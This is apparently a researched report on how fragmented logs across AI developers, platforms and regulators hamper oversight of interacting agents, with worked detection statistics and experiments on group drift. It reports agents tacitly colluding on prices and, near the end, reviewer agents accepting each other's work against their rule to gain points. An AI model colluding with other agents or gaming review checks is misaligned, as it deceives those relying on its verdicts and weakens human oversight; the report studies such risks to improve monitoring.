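# Fragmented visibility in the oversight of interacting AI agents

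## What developers, platforms and regulators each see when AI agents interact

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process claims and write code, and some have begun to let them negotiate and buy. When both parties to a deal use agents, the agents exchange messages, often with no person reading along, and different companies may supply the models behind them. Each company keeps records of its own part. The result is fragmented visibility, which means that information about what many agents are doing together exists, but no single developer, platform operator or regulator has all of it. Slow changes are the most likely to go unnoticed, because a sudden failure usually causes somebody a loss and gives them a reason to complain.

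### One purchase, party by party

Suppose a company sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace where sellers also have agents. The agent is there to buy server hardware and has authority to spend up to $20,000. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar purchase. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, prepared that report for the country's government.

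The details of this example are invented. The buyer's agent runs on Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model that the buyer rents through Microsoft's cloud. The seller's agent runs on an OpenAI model. The two agents haggle for a few days through the marketplace's messaging system, and the seller's agent uses another company's freight calculator during the negotiation. The agents settle on $17,000 with delivery in two weeks.

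The buyer's model needs the instruction, the spending limit and the conversation so far to write each message, so the software around it sends all of that to the machines where the model runs. Anthropic, as the developer, therefore receives the $20,000 limit, the model's reasoning before each offer and everything the seller's agent wrote. OpenAI receives the seller's lowest acceptable price, the reasoning of the seller's model, the freight call and the buyer's messages. The marketplace, as platform operator, holds the messages that passed through it and the final price, but not either side's limit or reasoning. Unlike either developer, it can compare this sale with thousands of others.

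A tool provider knows only the outputs that concern its own service, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes. A freight company, for example, receives a weight and two postcodes. How much a cloud host sees depends on the contract. *Clarification Need* (Meyer, 2026), a customer's question on a Microsoft forum, cites documentation under which Anthropic processes the prompts and replies while Microsoft manages identity and billing. This is second-hand evidence about one host, and others may divide the work differently.

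The two deployers, meaning the companies on whose behalf the agents act, can log whatever their own agents do, but that record can be incomplete. When an agent hands part of a task to another firm's agent, the deployer may not know which agents worked on its behalf, as the law student Anita Srinivasan argued in a 2026 post on liability. A regulator receives nothing as the purchase happens and would have to ask for information under powers that a later section sets out.

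When other companies' software uses Anthropic's models through its API, Anthropic ordinarily deletes the inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. It keeps content that its classifiers flag as a violation for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and lets approved customers exclude their content from them. Data that an agent sends to an outside tool server is subject to that server's own policy.

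Anthropic and OpenAI have recently taken different approaches to data retention. Anthropic now requires at least 30 days of retention for its strongest models, including Fable 5.1, on its own platform and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, although it tells some organisations that they may use Fable without this retention. OpenAI has announced a method for checking conversations that it does not keep. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two policies as competing offers to business customers.

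Deployers can hold records for far longer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a six-year retention period for the activity feed offered to business customers, and a six-year default for transcripts of sessions on users' own machines. A private buyer's records may disappear much sooner, because users of consumer accounts can delete a chat, and Anthropic then clears it from its back-end storage within 30 days (*How long do you store my data?*).

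| Party | What it records | What it does not receive | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the buyer's model (Anthropic) | The buyer's instruction and limit, the model's reasoning and tool calls, every message from the seller's agent | The seller's lowest price, reasoning and freight call; the model behind the seller's agent | At least 30 days for the strongest models, generally up to 30 for others; flagged content up to 2 years |
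| Developer of the seller's model (OpenAI) | The seller's instruction and lowest price, the model's reasoning, the freight call, every message from the buyer's agent | The buyer's limit and reasoning; the model behind the buyer's agent | Up to 30 days by default; generally no content under zero retention |
| Cloud host (Microsoft) | Identity and billing; content only under some contracts | The rest of the marketplace; anything the seller's agent did out of view | As the contract provides |
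| Platform operator (the marketplace) | Accounts, listings, messages sent through it, final prices | Either side's limits, reasoning and outside tool calls; deals made elsewhere | Its own policy |
| Tool provider (the freight company) | The calls it receives and its answers | The negotiation, the price, the reason for the call | Its own policy |
| Deployer (buyer or seller) | Its own agent's instructions, actions and messages; its internal approvals | The inside of the other agent; other firms' deals | Its own choice; 6 years by default for some Anthropic records |
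| Regulator | Nothing, unless it asks or somebody reports | The transaction and its context | Not applicable |

Each developer has a full transcript of what the other side's agent sent, and a person who read it would learn a good deal. But the transcript does not include the other agent's reasoning, tools, owner or other dealings. It usually also lacks a counterparty label, a log field identifying the model or company on the other side. Reid and colleagues expect many counterparties to draw on the same few commercial models, but a deployer cannot observe this unless the rules of the shared environment require participants to disclose which models they use.

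Two ways the purchase could go wrong show when that matters. In the first, from Reid and colleagues, the buyer's staff notice during the talks that they meant to authorise $10,000 and lower the limit in their access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The buyer can work out what happened without outside help, because its own systems hold the records of both the limit change and the agent's actions.

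In the second case, "delivery in two weeks" means arrival to one agent and dispatch to the other. Reid and colleagues treat such misreadings as silent failures, since each agent acts on its own interpretation and each log, read alone, shows an agent doing its job. Someone needs both records to detect the problem. When records on either side of a company boundary do not link up, Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain. They propose a shared log to which each participant adds signed entries.

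### Drift and entrenchment

A misread delivery date is one event on one day, whereas ecosystem-level drift is a gradual change in the joint behaviour of many agents that may not be visible in any agent tested alone.

Suppose that every seller's agent asks 1 per cent more than last week's average sale price, and that every buyer's agent accepts any offer within 2 per cent of that average. Although neither rule changes, each week's sales close 1 per cent higher, and after 26 weeks the price has risen by about 30 per cent (1.01^26 ≈ 1.30). If either agent were tested alone with a fixed average price, it would behave exactly as it did on its first day. In a real market the rise would slow or stop sooner, if only because buyers have budgets. The mechanism does not depend on these particular numbers. The price rises because each week's sales change the average that all the agents react to.

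Drift differs from two more familiar problems, incidents and changes to a single model. An incident is a discrete failure with a date and usually a victim, so somebody can report it. When a developer alters a model, it can find what changed by running the old and new versions on the same tests. Drift may have no date to report, no altered version to compare and nobody who minds. Reid and colleagues describe sellers' agents that each learn, from watching prices, that rivals match every cut and often follow a rise, until the whole group charges more than competition would allow. The sellers gain from this, so they have little reason to look for it. Drift can also be innocent, as when agents abbreviate their messages to save effort and people gradually lose the ability to read them.

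The 30-day retention periods may be too short to reveal a gradual effect. In the example above, four weeks of records contain a rise of about 4 per cent, which a busy market could easily produce by chance. Chan and colleagues warned that logs may have to be kept for longer than the agents they describe, because some effects are both delayed and diffuse. A developer could compute weekly statistics and keep them after deleting the conversations, but someone would have to choose the right statistics before the deletion. Where the customer's contract permits it, Anthropic reserves a roughly similar right to anonymise data for research or statistics and keep it for longer.

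A changed pattern is entrenched when others depend on it so much that reversing it becomes difficult or impossible. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens and interviews applicants, decides whom to hire and then judges how the hires perform. A bias in such a system could become entrenched in a company before anyone noticed, and its worst effects might be visible only across many companies. Reid and colleagues list norm lock-in as a similar risk to plan for, in which habits that agents pick up informally could become hard to change once enough agents comply, and could outlast the agents that started them. They also discuss the possibility that agents might come to shape or capture the infrastructure they use, which they say nobody has yet observed at scale.

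If entrenchment does happen, problems need to be found and addressed before it sets in. A regulator that discovers the 30 per cent rise after sellers have written it into long contracts and budgets can do much less about it.

### Where a vantage point exists

The setting in which agents meet determines whether anyone could watch for drift. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect all of them, as with coding assistants on a private codebase. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment and accept its rules, as in the hardware marketplace. In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and the only common rules are those that participants choose to adopt.

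The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), starts from the premise that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. Someone therefore has to examine the whole system even in the first tier, where the owner is at least able to do so.

In the second tier, the marketplace is well placed to monitor the agents. Reid and colleagues propose that it monitor prices across all sellers and suspend trading when supposedly independent agents move together. It can observe only its own activity, so it would miss a pattern that runs across several marketplaces and is faint in each. Still, this tier has an operator with data and the authority to act.

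When the same purchase happens on the open web, the buyer's agent finds the seller's agent in a public registry and writes to it directly. The marketplace row of the table no longer applies, and the marketplace was the only party that saw both sides of many deals. Reid and colleagues write that "no platform sits between participants" in this setting, so by default no one has that view or maintains the monitoring. Participants could build a substitute, and Reid and colleagues mention distributed monitoring among volunteers and statistical detection from partial views, but judge both to be at an early stage.

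The purchase is also somewhat ahead of common practice. The Gradient Institute's industry consultation in mid-2026 found that organisations rarely connected agents deliberately and gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks. Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers are still represented by humans. This weakens any claim that large-scale drift is already under way in commerce. It also means monitoring arrangements are still easy to change, whereas Reid and colleagues expect them to become expensive or impossible to retrofit once large numbers of agents are running.

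### Identifiers, monitoring and logs since 2024

In January 2024, when agents still failed at many simple tasks, Chan and colleagues proposed three measures. An agent identifier shows other parties that an agent is involved in an interaction, or which agent it is. It can carry an "agent card" with facts about the underlying model, the particular instance and the people responsible. Real-time monitoring uses automated checks to flag or stop conduct as it occurs. Activity logs store inputs and outputs so that investigators can later reconstruct events. Chan and colleagues asked for further study before anyone introduced the measures, largely because of the risks to privacy.

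Monitoring and logging have since become routine inside individual companies, but they generally cover only each company's own traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks show only across several interactions, while its existing checks for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions and passes OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert, while the content stays under the customer's control. This extends monitoring beyond single interactions, but only for traffic with OpenAI's own models. Chan and colleagues had imagined a broader monitor that would use identifiers to track which agents dealt with one another and raise a flag when, for example, their prices moved in step.

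Logs typically don't record the handoff between agents, according to Srinivasan. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for tracing what software does, has published conventions for recording agents' actions and tool calls, but Srinivasan finds no legal duty to use such tools.

Identifiers have advanced furthest in payments. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, and the merchant and the banks on both sides of a card purchase can now recognise that an agent made it. On the wider web, a deployer can have its agent identify itself by attaching a marker such as Web Bot Auth to its requests to websites. But the scheme is voluntary, and an agent without a marker looks like any other visitor. Reid and colleagues report that the technical standards for stronger credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues them to agents yet. In 2024 Chan and colleagues suggested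 modelling such a body on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. Two and a half years later, the Gradient Institute made the same comparison and found that nobody had built the equivalent. The American standards agency NIST has named agent identity a research priority, but until such work succeeds, two companies that wanted to join their logs would often have no reliable way to tell which entries belong together.

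Self-hosted models, which run on the user's own or rented machines, leave a gap in all of these records. If the seller in the example ran a downloaded model in its back office, the model's developer would receive no logs, so the developer's row for that side of the table would be empty. The marketplace and Anthropic would still have the seller's messages, but no record of what produced them. Reid and colleagues add that such agents have no natural issuer of identifiers, because a commercial platform gains nothing by vouching for agents it does not control. Chan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Companies that rent out computing power can notice very large deployments and ask about them, and tool providers can refuse agents that do not identify themselves. The second remedy fails against an agent that uses a website the way a person would, and both give more power to a small number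 of firms.

### Remedies and objections

Proposals for combining what each party sees take three forms. In a data-sharing arrangement, companies agree to pass information to one another or to a common body. In an incident-reporting pool, many organisations report individual failures to a single recipient. With regulator-held telemetry, a public authority or a body it supervises continuously receives activity records, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

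Each form meets some mix of three objections. The antitrust objection is that rivals who share information will use it to restrict competition or exclude others. The privacy objection is that a record of an agent's actions can amount to a record of the person it served, as Chan and colleagues warned. The competitive objection is that a company's rivals would gain from the information it shared, which gives the company a reason to withhold it.

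## A worked example of what one company can and cannot detect

How much a single developer misses depends on its market share and on whose agents its own interact with. This section uses an invented market with round numbers. Developer A supplies the models behind 40 per cent of the agents, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent. The other 20 per cent run on self-hosted models, so no developer receives their logs. Agents meet at random and have 1 million two-agent interactions a month.

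### Shares of the market and shares of the record

A developer holds one side of an interaction when it has the instructions, reasoning and tool calls of the agent on that side. The chance that both agents run on A's models is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. The chance that exactly one does is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. In the remaining 36 per cent of interactions (0.6 × 0.6), neither does, and A has no data. The same calculations for the other developers, and for a pool of all three, give these results.

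| Who holds the logs | Both sides | One side | Neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| B | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| C | 2.25% | 25.5% | 72.25% |
| A, B and C together | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The three developers, working separately, hold both sides of a combined 24.5 per cent of interactions. The pool holds both sides of 64 per cent. The additional 39.5 per cent are interactions between agents of two of these developers, where each company has half of the record and would have to join it to the other half.

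Longer chains are harder to see in full. If a task passes through four agents, the chance that a single developer supplies all of them is 0.4⁴ + 0.25⁴ + 0.15⁴, or about 3 per cent. The pool covers the whole chain in 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of cases. The other 59 per cent include at least one self-hosted agent, so no agreement among the three developers would let them see the whole chain.

### How many interactions it takes to notice a small change

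Company A may be able to notice that something has changed even with only half the record. Suppose that one interaction in 1,000 ends in a harmful outcome, such as a purchase on terms the buyer had ruled out, and that the rate then rises to 1.2 per 1,000, but only when A's agents interact with B's. Suppose also that A can recognise the outcome from its own side, which is a generous assumption.

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

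n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of interactions needed in each period, before and after the change, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm. At the conventional 5 per cent significance level, a test will report a change in one case out of 20 when nothing has changed. The value of z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of noticing a change that is real, and the convention is 80 per cent. *Statistical primer* lists the corresponding values as 1.960 and 0.842. The steps are then:

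- (1.960 + 0.842)² ≈ 7.85
- 0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0012 × 0.9988 ≈ 0.0021976
- (0.0012 − 0.001)² = 0.00000004
- n ≈ 7.85 × 0.0021976 / 0.00000004 ≈ 431,000

In 431,000 interactions, A would expect 431 harmful outcomes before the change and about 517 after it, a difference of 86. The standard deviation of that difference is about 31 (the square root of 431 + 517). The expected difference is therefore about 2.8 times its standard deviation, which matches the sum of the two z-values.

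Meetings between A's and B's agents make up 20 per cent of the market (2 × 0.4 × 0.25). A takes part in 64 per cent of the market, so these meetings are 31.25 per cent of A's traffic. To collect 431,000 of them, A has to go through about 1.4 million of its interactions in each period, which is a little over two months of traffic.

This calculation assumes that A can tell which of its interactions were with B's agents. Without a counterparty label, A can only watch the overall rate. Because the rise of 0.2 per 1,000 affects only 31.25 per cent of A's traffic, the overall rate rises by 0.0625, from 1.0 to 1.0625 per 1,000. By the same formula, A would need about 4.1 million interactions in each period, or six and a half months of traffic before the change and six and a half after it. With only 1.4 million in each period, A's chance of detecting the change would be about 37 per cent without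 the label, compared with 80 per cent with it.

So adding one field to the log cuts the required sample by two-thirds. The reduction is larger when the drift affects a smaller share of A's traffic. If that share is s, the required sample grows roughly as 1/s with the label and as 1/s² without it. If the drift affects only a twentieth of A's traffic, the label would reduce the required sample by a factor of nearly 20.

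Online retailers face the same dilution when they test small changes to their websites. Das, Lee and Sinha (2024), in *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity*, describe tests at Amazon in which an old and a new model often produce the same page, so many page views add only noise. Identifying which views differ takes a lot of computation when there are billions a day, so they checked a random sample instead. This reduced the standard error of the result by 36.48 per cent, about as much as collecting two and a half times as much data would. A might likewise need to identify the counterparty in only a sample of its interactions. But the Amazon method estimates how exposed each product is to the change, so a similar method would help A only if some of its customers dealt with B's agents much more than others did.

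### Why the real figures would be higher

A would not know in advance that the problem lay with B. If it ran separate tests for meetings with A's, B's, C's and unlabelled agents, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm would be about 19 per cent. The usual remedy, dividing the 5 per cent among the four tests, raises the requirement to about 613,000 A–B interactions, or 2 million in all, which is still half of what A needs without the label.

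The formula also assumes that interactions are independent, and Gan warns that clustered data reduce the effective sample size. Agents' logs are likely to be clustered, because one deployer may run the same instructions thousands of times and get similar results. With 100 interactions per deployer and a correlation of 0.01 among them, the standard correction (1 + 99 × 0.01) roughly doubles the required sample size.

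Slow change is probably the biggest obstacle to detection. The calculation compares a steady period before the change with a steady period after it, and gradual drift has no such periods. If the rate climbs evenly from 1.0 to 1.2 over a year, neighbouring months differ by only a twelfth of the full rise. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a month-to-month comparison needs about 144 times the sample, or roughly 60 million A–B interactions. The invented market produces 200,000 a month. A would have to compare this year with last year, using monthly counts it had split by counterparty before deleting the conversations.

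The label has limits that a larger sample would not remove. With it, A can tell that the extra harm comes from meetings with B's agents, but A cannot see those agents' reasoning and so may be unable to find the cause. And if the drift arose between B's and C's agents, which account for 7.5 per cent of the market, A would have no record of it with or without labels.

### Can a large developer generalise from its own traffic?

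One could object that these problems shouldn't matter to a company with millions of interactions. Pollsters describe whole countries from a few thousand interviews, and A takes part in nearly two-thirds of all interactions in this market.

The objection is right when the drift is the same everywhere. If every pair of agents went from 1.0 to 1.2 harmful outcomes per 1,000 interactions, A could detect the increase by comparing any 431,000 of its interactions from each period, without labels or outside help. Even C, the smallest developer, would need only about seven weeks of traffic from before the change and seven weeks from after it. A shared cause, such as a popular tool that starts returning bad data to everybody, could produce such drift.

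Extrapolating from one company's traffic to the whole market fails when the drift occurs in mixed interactions. In the original example, the harm rate rises by 4 per cent across the market, but by about 6 per cent in A's traffic, 9 per cent in B's and not at all in C's. Each company would measure its own traffic correctly but misjudge the market from it, and C would conclude from good data that nothing had happened. A would also find nothing in laboratory tests with its own agents on both sides, however many it ran. A pollster avoids this kind of error by drawing people at random from the whole country, whereas A's sample contains only interactions that involve A.

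A's own model updates can also hide the change. Suppose that during the same months A releases a model that lowers the harm rate by 0.0625 per 1,000 in all its interactions. A's overall rate stays at exactly 1.0, even though the rate has risen to 1.1375 in meetings with B's agents and fallen to 0.9375 in all others. With labels, A could compare the two groups over the same period and see their rates diverge.

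Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a comparison group in much the same way. They built 99 agents, each imitating a member of the US Congress using that politician's tweets up to a given date, and questioned them at 14 points between 2018 and 2024. The agents' answers changed on every topic, including sweets, but the changes clustered significantly around the pandemic only for public health (p = 0.014, against 0.11 for general politics and 0.956 for sweets). The questions about sweets therefore provide a baseline for drift unrelated to the pandemic.

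This method needs only an agent's answers, so in principle A could apply it to B's agents without seeing B's logs. But Bridgeford and Helm collected 2,500 answers per topic from each agent at every date, and B's customers have little reason to let a rival collect that many. Like any test of single agents, the method may also miss ecosystem-level drift. The next section covers experiments on whether groups of real models drift this way.

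### When agents do not meet at random

The least realistic assumption in this example is that agents meet at random. A firm may use one developer's models throughout, so that its agents mostly meet agents from the same developer. In a marketplace where buyers prefer one developer and sellers prefer another, agents may mostly meet agents from a different developer. The table keeps the same market shares and the same rise from 1.0 to 1.2, and changes only which agents meet each other.

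| Who meets whom | A holds both sides | A holds one side | A–B share of A's traffic | Sample with label | Sample without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16% | 48% | 31% | 1.4 million | 4.1 million |
| Half of meetings are with the same supplier's agents, the rest at random | 28% | 24% | 19% | 2.2 million | 10.8 million |
| A supplies 80% of buyers and no sellers; B supplies half of sellers and no buyers | 0% | 80% | 50% | 0.9 million | 1.6 million |

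In the second row, A has more complete records than before but is much less able to notice the problem, because the meetings that went wrong are now a smaller part of its traffic. In the third row, A never has records of both sides of an interaction, yet it needs the smallest sample. Complete records help an investigator explain a particular case, but for noticing a change in a rate, it matters more that A takes part in many of the affected interactions and can identify them.

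Four-agent chains are even more sensitive to which agents interact with each other. If every handoff follows the second row's pattern, a single developer holds the entire chain in about 23 per cent of cases, up from 3 per cent, and the pool holds it in about 58 per cent, up from 41 per cent. To know how much it is missing, a company would have to measure these patterns, which requires the labels.

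### Mapping who deals with whom

A harm rate is useful only to someone who already knows which harm to count. Interaction-graph analysis is used instead to find changes in the pattern of dealings between agents. Each agent is a point on the graph, and each dealing between two agents adds weight to the line between them.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes such monitoring to detect the emergence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do any task that people routinely do. The paper argues that this might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that pass work to one another, and that people might not recognise it at once. The monitor would search the graph for groups of agents that are consolidating into a core, especially if a group's problem-solving ability jumps while it gathers resources and coordinates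 more closely. The paper proposes combining this search with methods that detect abrupt changes in behaviour, and cites Bridgeford and Helm's.

The same records would also allow more ordinary checks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest searching a market's transactions for goods or money that travel in a circle and, like Reid and colleagues, for prices that move together. They want the monitor to compare outcomes as well as messages, since agents can collude without exchanging messages.

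*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of a simulated world of language-model agents, illustrates how the map is made. Messages, exchanges of objects, transfers of energy and shared location each add a fixed amount to the strength of the link between two agents, and theft subtracts from it. An algorithm then finds communities of closely linked agents, and a language model reads the logs of each community. The researchers choose how much each kind of event counts, so the communities depend partly on their judgement. They also add up events over the entire run, so a community can include agents that never existed at the same time. A monitor looking for drift would instead need a separate map for each week or month, so that it could compare them.

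The data requirements are heavy. Tomašev and colleagues call for a permanent cryptographic identifier for each agent, tied to a legal owner in a central directory, and for a tamper-proof ledger of transactions and decisions. They also want standardised logs of prompts, tool calls and the state of the environment for tracing failures. Even then the map can be misleading, because owners can delete and restart an agent, copy it, or have it act through other agents, and the existing methods for finding groups come from the study of human social networks.

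A counterparty label that names only the company is too coarse for detecting patterns such as circular trading. Suppose three agents in the invented market trade in a circle. A has a record of all three trades if at least two of the agents are its own, which happens in about 35 per cent of cases. But if the third agent belongs to someone else, A must also know that its two agents dealt with the same outsider, and the label "an agent from B" doesn't establish that. Without agent-level identifiers, A can confirm the circle only when all three agents are its own, which happens in about 6 per cent of cases. The pool could confirm about 51 per cent of circles from its own agents alone, and about 90 per cent if the self-hosted agents also carried identifiers.

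Tomašev and colleagues describe a future, enclosed market whose operator can require all this, but they do not test the design. Reid and colleagues think a marketplace could run graph monitoring, but that the open web still lacks the infrastructure for it. A group of developers could assemble part of the map from their logs. For simple counts, such as the number of harmful outcomes for each pair of developers, they might not need to exchange the logs, because there are ways to compute joint totals without revealing each member's data.

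## Group behaviour in test populations and on Moltbook

The drift in the worked example was an assumption. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments with real models to test whether groups of agents change in ways that tests of single agents miss. Most put a few agents, or a few dozen, into a simple game. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is far larger and much harder to interpret.

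### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how agents come to share a convention when nobody imposes one. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025. The agents played the naming game, which researchers had already used for the same purpose with people and in computer simulations. A round goes like this:

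1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
2. Each agent receives a list of permitted names, which are single letters in random order, and a record of its own last five rounds.
3. Each agent picks a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise both lose 50.
5. The program adds the result to both agents' records and picks another pair.

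Each population consisted of copies of one model, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models from Meta. The prompt describes a game between two players and does not mention a larger group, so agents have a reason to match their current partner but none to seek general agreement. Even so, with ten letters to choose from, every population settled on a single letter. All did so by about the 15th round except those running Llama 2, the oldest model, which took longer. Llama 3 populations of 200 agents also converged.

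Some letters won more often than they would if all the letters were interchangeable. Sometimes a test of one agent explains why. Given the whole alphabet and an empty record, a Llama 3 agent overwhelmingly picks A, and groups of Llama 3 agents do too. The results are more surprising in games with only two letters, Q and M. The table shows how often single agents chose M on their first move, how many of 40 groups ended up using M, and how many "committed" agents, which always play the other letter, were needed to overturn each convention.

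| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

None of the first-move figures differs significantly from 50 per cent. Individual Llama 3 agents leaned slightly towards Q, yet all 40 groups ended on M. The result for Claude is weaker, because a fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

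The bias comes from the way agents respond to their records. A Llama 3.1 agent that has just matched its partner nearly always repeats its letter, and one that has just failed nearly always switches. This keeps the letters about even over the first two rounds. The bias appears in the third round, among agents that have failed twice. An agent that played M and then Q, meeting the opposite letter each time, goes back to M in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that failed with Q and then M goes back to Q in only 45 per cent. Averaged over the likely histories, the chance of playing M in the third round is 56 per cent. Agents then meet M more often in successful rounds and repeat it, until the whole group uses it.

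A tester who looked only at first moves would miss this. Testing later moves could reveal some of it without running a group, since Flint Ashery and colleagues obtained these percentages by giving single agents prepared histories. But the tester would also need to know which histories a group produces and how often. Someone forecasting the result for Llama 3.1 from the second round, when Q was slightly ahead, would have picked the wrong letter.

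### Overturning a convention

As the table shows, the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent of the population (1 agent in 48) to 67 per cent. Comparable experiments with people put the threshold at about 25 per cent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the convention Q without outside pressure. The figures for models are rough because they come from ten runs per setting, or three for Llama 3.

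A population can change conventions quickly. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a run in which six committed agents in a population of 24 replaced an established convention within 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent. Someone comparing monthly totals might see the old convention one month and the new one the next, with nothing in between. There can be some warning, though, because when the minority is too small to win, the population settles into a mixture of both conventions, which a count of the letters would reveal.

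In a later study from the same group, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the share of committed agents needed to shift a population from one convention to another, for every pair among eight conventions. They used four small open models and a mathematical approximation for large populations, which they checked against simulations. In populations running a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could shift the group from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. Committed agents could sometimes reach a convention by way of an intermediate one when a direct attempt would have needed a majority or failed. Fewer than a tenth of these two-step routes needed less total commitment than the direct one. Still, a convention that withstands one alternative may give way to another, so a single test is weak evidence that it is stable.

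Each of these populations contained only one model, unlike a market in which several developers' agents meet. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with mixed groups from seven model families, in which the stronger model's convention prevailed. If the same thing happens in commerce, one developer's agents could adopt new conventions because a rival released a stronger model. The first developer would not find the cause in its own release history.

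### Coordination that results do not reveal

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a different game. Each agent in a group of ten proposes a whole number, and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of their group or what the others proposed, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so it helps if they take different roles.

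Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a character with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of the tests for group-level structure uses this measure:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, measured as its distance from an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the ten agents' separate contributions do when added up.

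About 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed this test at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce, but the evidence pooled across groups was very strong under all three prompts (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Somebody watching one group would therefore probably have found nothing. In a separate test, the combined guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error under the third prompt (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴) but not under the other two.

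The groups found the number about equally often under all three prompts, so an overseer who tracked only success rates could not have told which groups coordinated. The tests for coordination require every agent's guesses, aligned by round. To check that the structure was real, Riedl shifted agents' records in time relative to one another. This preserves each agent's own pattern but destroys the alignment between agents. Companies with unlinked logs have something similar to these shifted records.

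The evidence is narrow because it all comes from one puzzle. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models and found similar results in the three more capable ones, while the smallest mostly failed to solve the puzzle.

### Changes of position, and changes that persist

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) compares agents alone and in a group more directly. The researchers gave ten agents firm and opposing views on subsidies for electric cars. In each of 20 rounds, every agent wrote a statement, read the others' statements and answered a six-question survey, which the researchers used to calculate its position between −1 and 1. In a control version, the agents answered the same survey 20 times without any discussion.

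Every agent from the five models tested stayed on its assigned side when alone. In discussion, an average of four in ten Claude Opus 5 agents ended up on the other side. These agents moved 0.51 on average, compared with 0.26 alone. GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved 0.33, compared with 0.16 alone, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash agents held their positions in both settings. A developer that tested its agents only one at a time would therefore not have found out which of these models' agents change sides in a group.

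The same study also contains a counterexample, a change that a test of single agents would have caught. In a more mixed panel, the spread of Claude Opus 5's positions fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it. Answering the survey repeatedly was therefore enough to produce the change, without agents persuading one another. The study repeated each setting only three to five times, and every group ran on one model.

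The timing of measurement also matters. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), Claude agents moved 2.5 points towards an extremist minority's values after one round of interaction, nearly as far as the other models' agents. By the fifth round the shift had fallen to 0.9 points, so a check only at the end would have missed most of the movement.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether a changed pattern of behaviour persists after its cause is removed, which comes close to testing entrenchment on a very small scale. Two agents checked each other's programming work and were allowed to accept it only after reading the other's complete log. The logs ran to thousands of characters, but the channel carried only 200 per message, so the agents could follow the rule only by rejecting the work. But they earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earned them points.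 Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted anyway.

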